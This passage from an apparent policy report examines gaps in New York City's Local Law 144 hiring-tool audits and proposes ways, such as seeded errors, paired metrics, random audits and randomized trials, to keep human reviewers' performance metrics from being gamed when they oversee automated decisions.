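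New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, leaves employers to judge for themselves whether it covers them. An employer that uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion must get an independent audit for race and sex bias every year, publish the results and notify candidates. But the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion, one of the conditions listed in *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), a presentation by DCWP, the city department that enforces the law. An employer can say that its recruiters give the score no more weight than the CV, and conclude that the law doesn't apply.

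For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other 373 employers had published no audit, but that does not prove that they broke the law. Some may have used no such tool, some may have used one that the law didn't cover, and some may have ignored their obligations. Outsiders can't tell which. A lawyer quoted by Law360 said that employers can "unilaterally opt out". An employer with a bad audit result has a particular reason to decide that the law doesn't apply, so the published audits may make the tools in use look better than they are.

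The regulator had the same difficulty. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI. Among 32 companies, the department found one problem and the state's auditors found at least 17 possible ones, according to AI Audits USA. The remedy is to make employers declare which tools they use and why they consider each one exempt, so that inspectors have a statement they can check.

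### Making the metrics harder to game

If the office replaces its seeded errors every month, caseworkers have less time to learn to recognize them. Writing and checking 20 new ones takes ten hours a month, at half an hour each. Telling a caseworker that she missed a seeded error reveals it, so the office then has to retire it. Managers can cheat too, by choosing obvious errors or hinting to caseworkers when to read carefully. Somebody who isn't judged by the results should choose the errors and their timing.

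**Audits of later outcomes.** Slight and colleagues compared what clinicians had promised with what the records later showed, and an office could check caseworkers' reasons the same way. Appeals are easier to count but reveal few errors. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal against a PxDx denial. If caseworkers miss 15 wrong refusals a month and 5% of those claimants appeal, fewer than one error a month comes to light. Appeals are also slow. One patient in ProPublica's report learned early in 2022 that Cigna would not pay for a $350 blood test, and an outside reviewer did not overturn the denial until late June. And since people rarely appeal against money they shouldn't have received, a caseworker judged by appeals can protect herself by approving every doubtful claim. Random audits avoid these problems but take about 15 minutes per file. Caseworkers could still defeat an audit by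 leaving an awkward document out of the file, unless the auditor sometimes telephones the claimant.

**Paired metrics.** An office can pair each metric with another that gets worse when people game the first. The 10% quota would push the false override rate from about 1% to about 7%, so tracking that rate would expose the gaming at once. Cigna could have paired its speed score with the rate at which appeals overturned doctors' decisions. Day kept asking for that rate but said nobody would tell her. Every added metric requires more auditing, however, and a caseworker can score well on both speed and accuracy by picking easy files, so the software should assign files at random.

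**Keeping scores out of pay and discipline.** In 2022 the pharmacy chain Walgreens dropped speed from its pharmacists' performance reviews after some people alleged that it could lead to dangerous mistakes. People have little reason to fake a score that has no consequences for them, but a manager can then do less about someone who approves everything without reading it. A promise not to use scores is also hard to keep once managers have them. Cigna said that its dashboard was not for evaluating doctors, but Day's performance plan set a target for her score. It would be safer to give managers only team averages, and to let an independent auditor investigate individuals when there is evidence of serious neglect. Team averages can hide a careless colleague, though, and they barely conceal individual scores in a team of two.

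Withholding individual scores also limits surveillance. A log detailed enough to show whether a caseworker read the payslip also records when she took a break. Day, who was already under pressure to work faster, developed depression and took several months of partial leave. An office should delete detailed logs once it has calculated the team's results, even though this makes later investigations harder.

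Outside auditors have less interest in a good result, but somebody still has to decide what they audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that Local Law 144 lets auditors decide how they get access to a tool, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. The law also doesn't specify whether the audit covers only the tool or also the people who use it, and an audit of the tool alone wouldn't detect rubber-stamping.

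The choice of data can hide a problem too. The city's guidance lets a vendor pool data from several employers, but *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) distinguishes results for all jobs together from results for each position. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women for one job, and the reverse for another. In each job, one sex is selected at half the rate of the other, yet the pooled rate is 30% for both. If the company chooses and pays its auditor, it can look for one who will accept the pooled figures. A regulator could instead assign auditors and prescribe what they test, but that system would be slower and more expensive.

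### Testing whether a metric survives

The most encouraging precedent comes from airport security. Screeners who detected more fictional weapons also did better when testers tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them, even though EU rules required extra training for low scorers. The metric therefore kept some of its value despite these consequences for individuals. But Buser and colleagues did not compare screeners with and without those consequences, so we can't tell from their study how much value it lost.

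Researchers could make that comparison across a group of benefits offices. Every office would calculate the same metric, such as the catch rate on seeded errors, but only half of them, chosen at random, would count it in staff appraisals. As in the study of metrics proposed earlier, researchers would also measure the false override rate and, hidden from all managers, the catch rate on the AI's own past errors.

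Suppose the catch rate on seeds rises from 60% to 80% in the offices that judge caseworkers by it. If the hidden catch rate rises too and the false override rate doesn't, the target has improved review. If the hidden rate stays at 60%, caseworkers have learned to catch more seeds but not more hidden errors. The researchers should also check whether the caseworkers with the best scores are still the ones who catch the most hidden errors. That can stop being true even while the average improves, and the metric is then no longer a fair basis for judging individuals.

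As in the proposed test of labels, detecting a rise from 60% to 70% takes about 350 results in each half of the trial. With 30 past errors per caseworker, each half needs at least 12 caseworkers, and probably several times as many, because colleagues in one office tend to learn the same tricks. The trial should run for at least a year so that caseworkers have time to learn them.

Some gaming can be detected sooner. If the office sets a five-minute minimum and review times suddenly cluster just above it, people are probably waiting until the time is up. An even spread of times would be less conclusive, since a caseworker could wait for a different length of time on each case.
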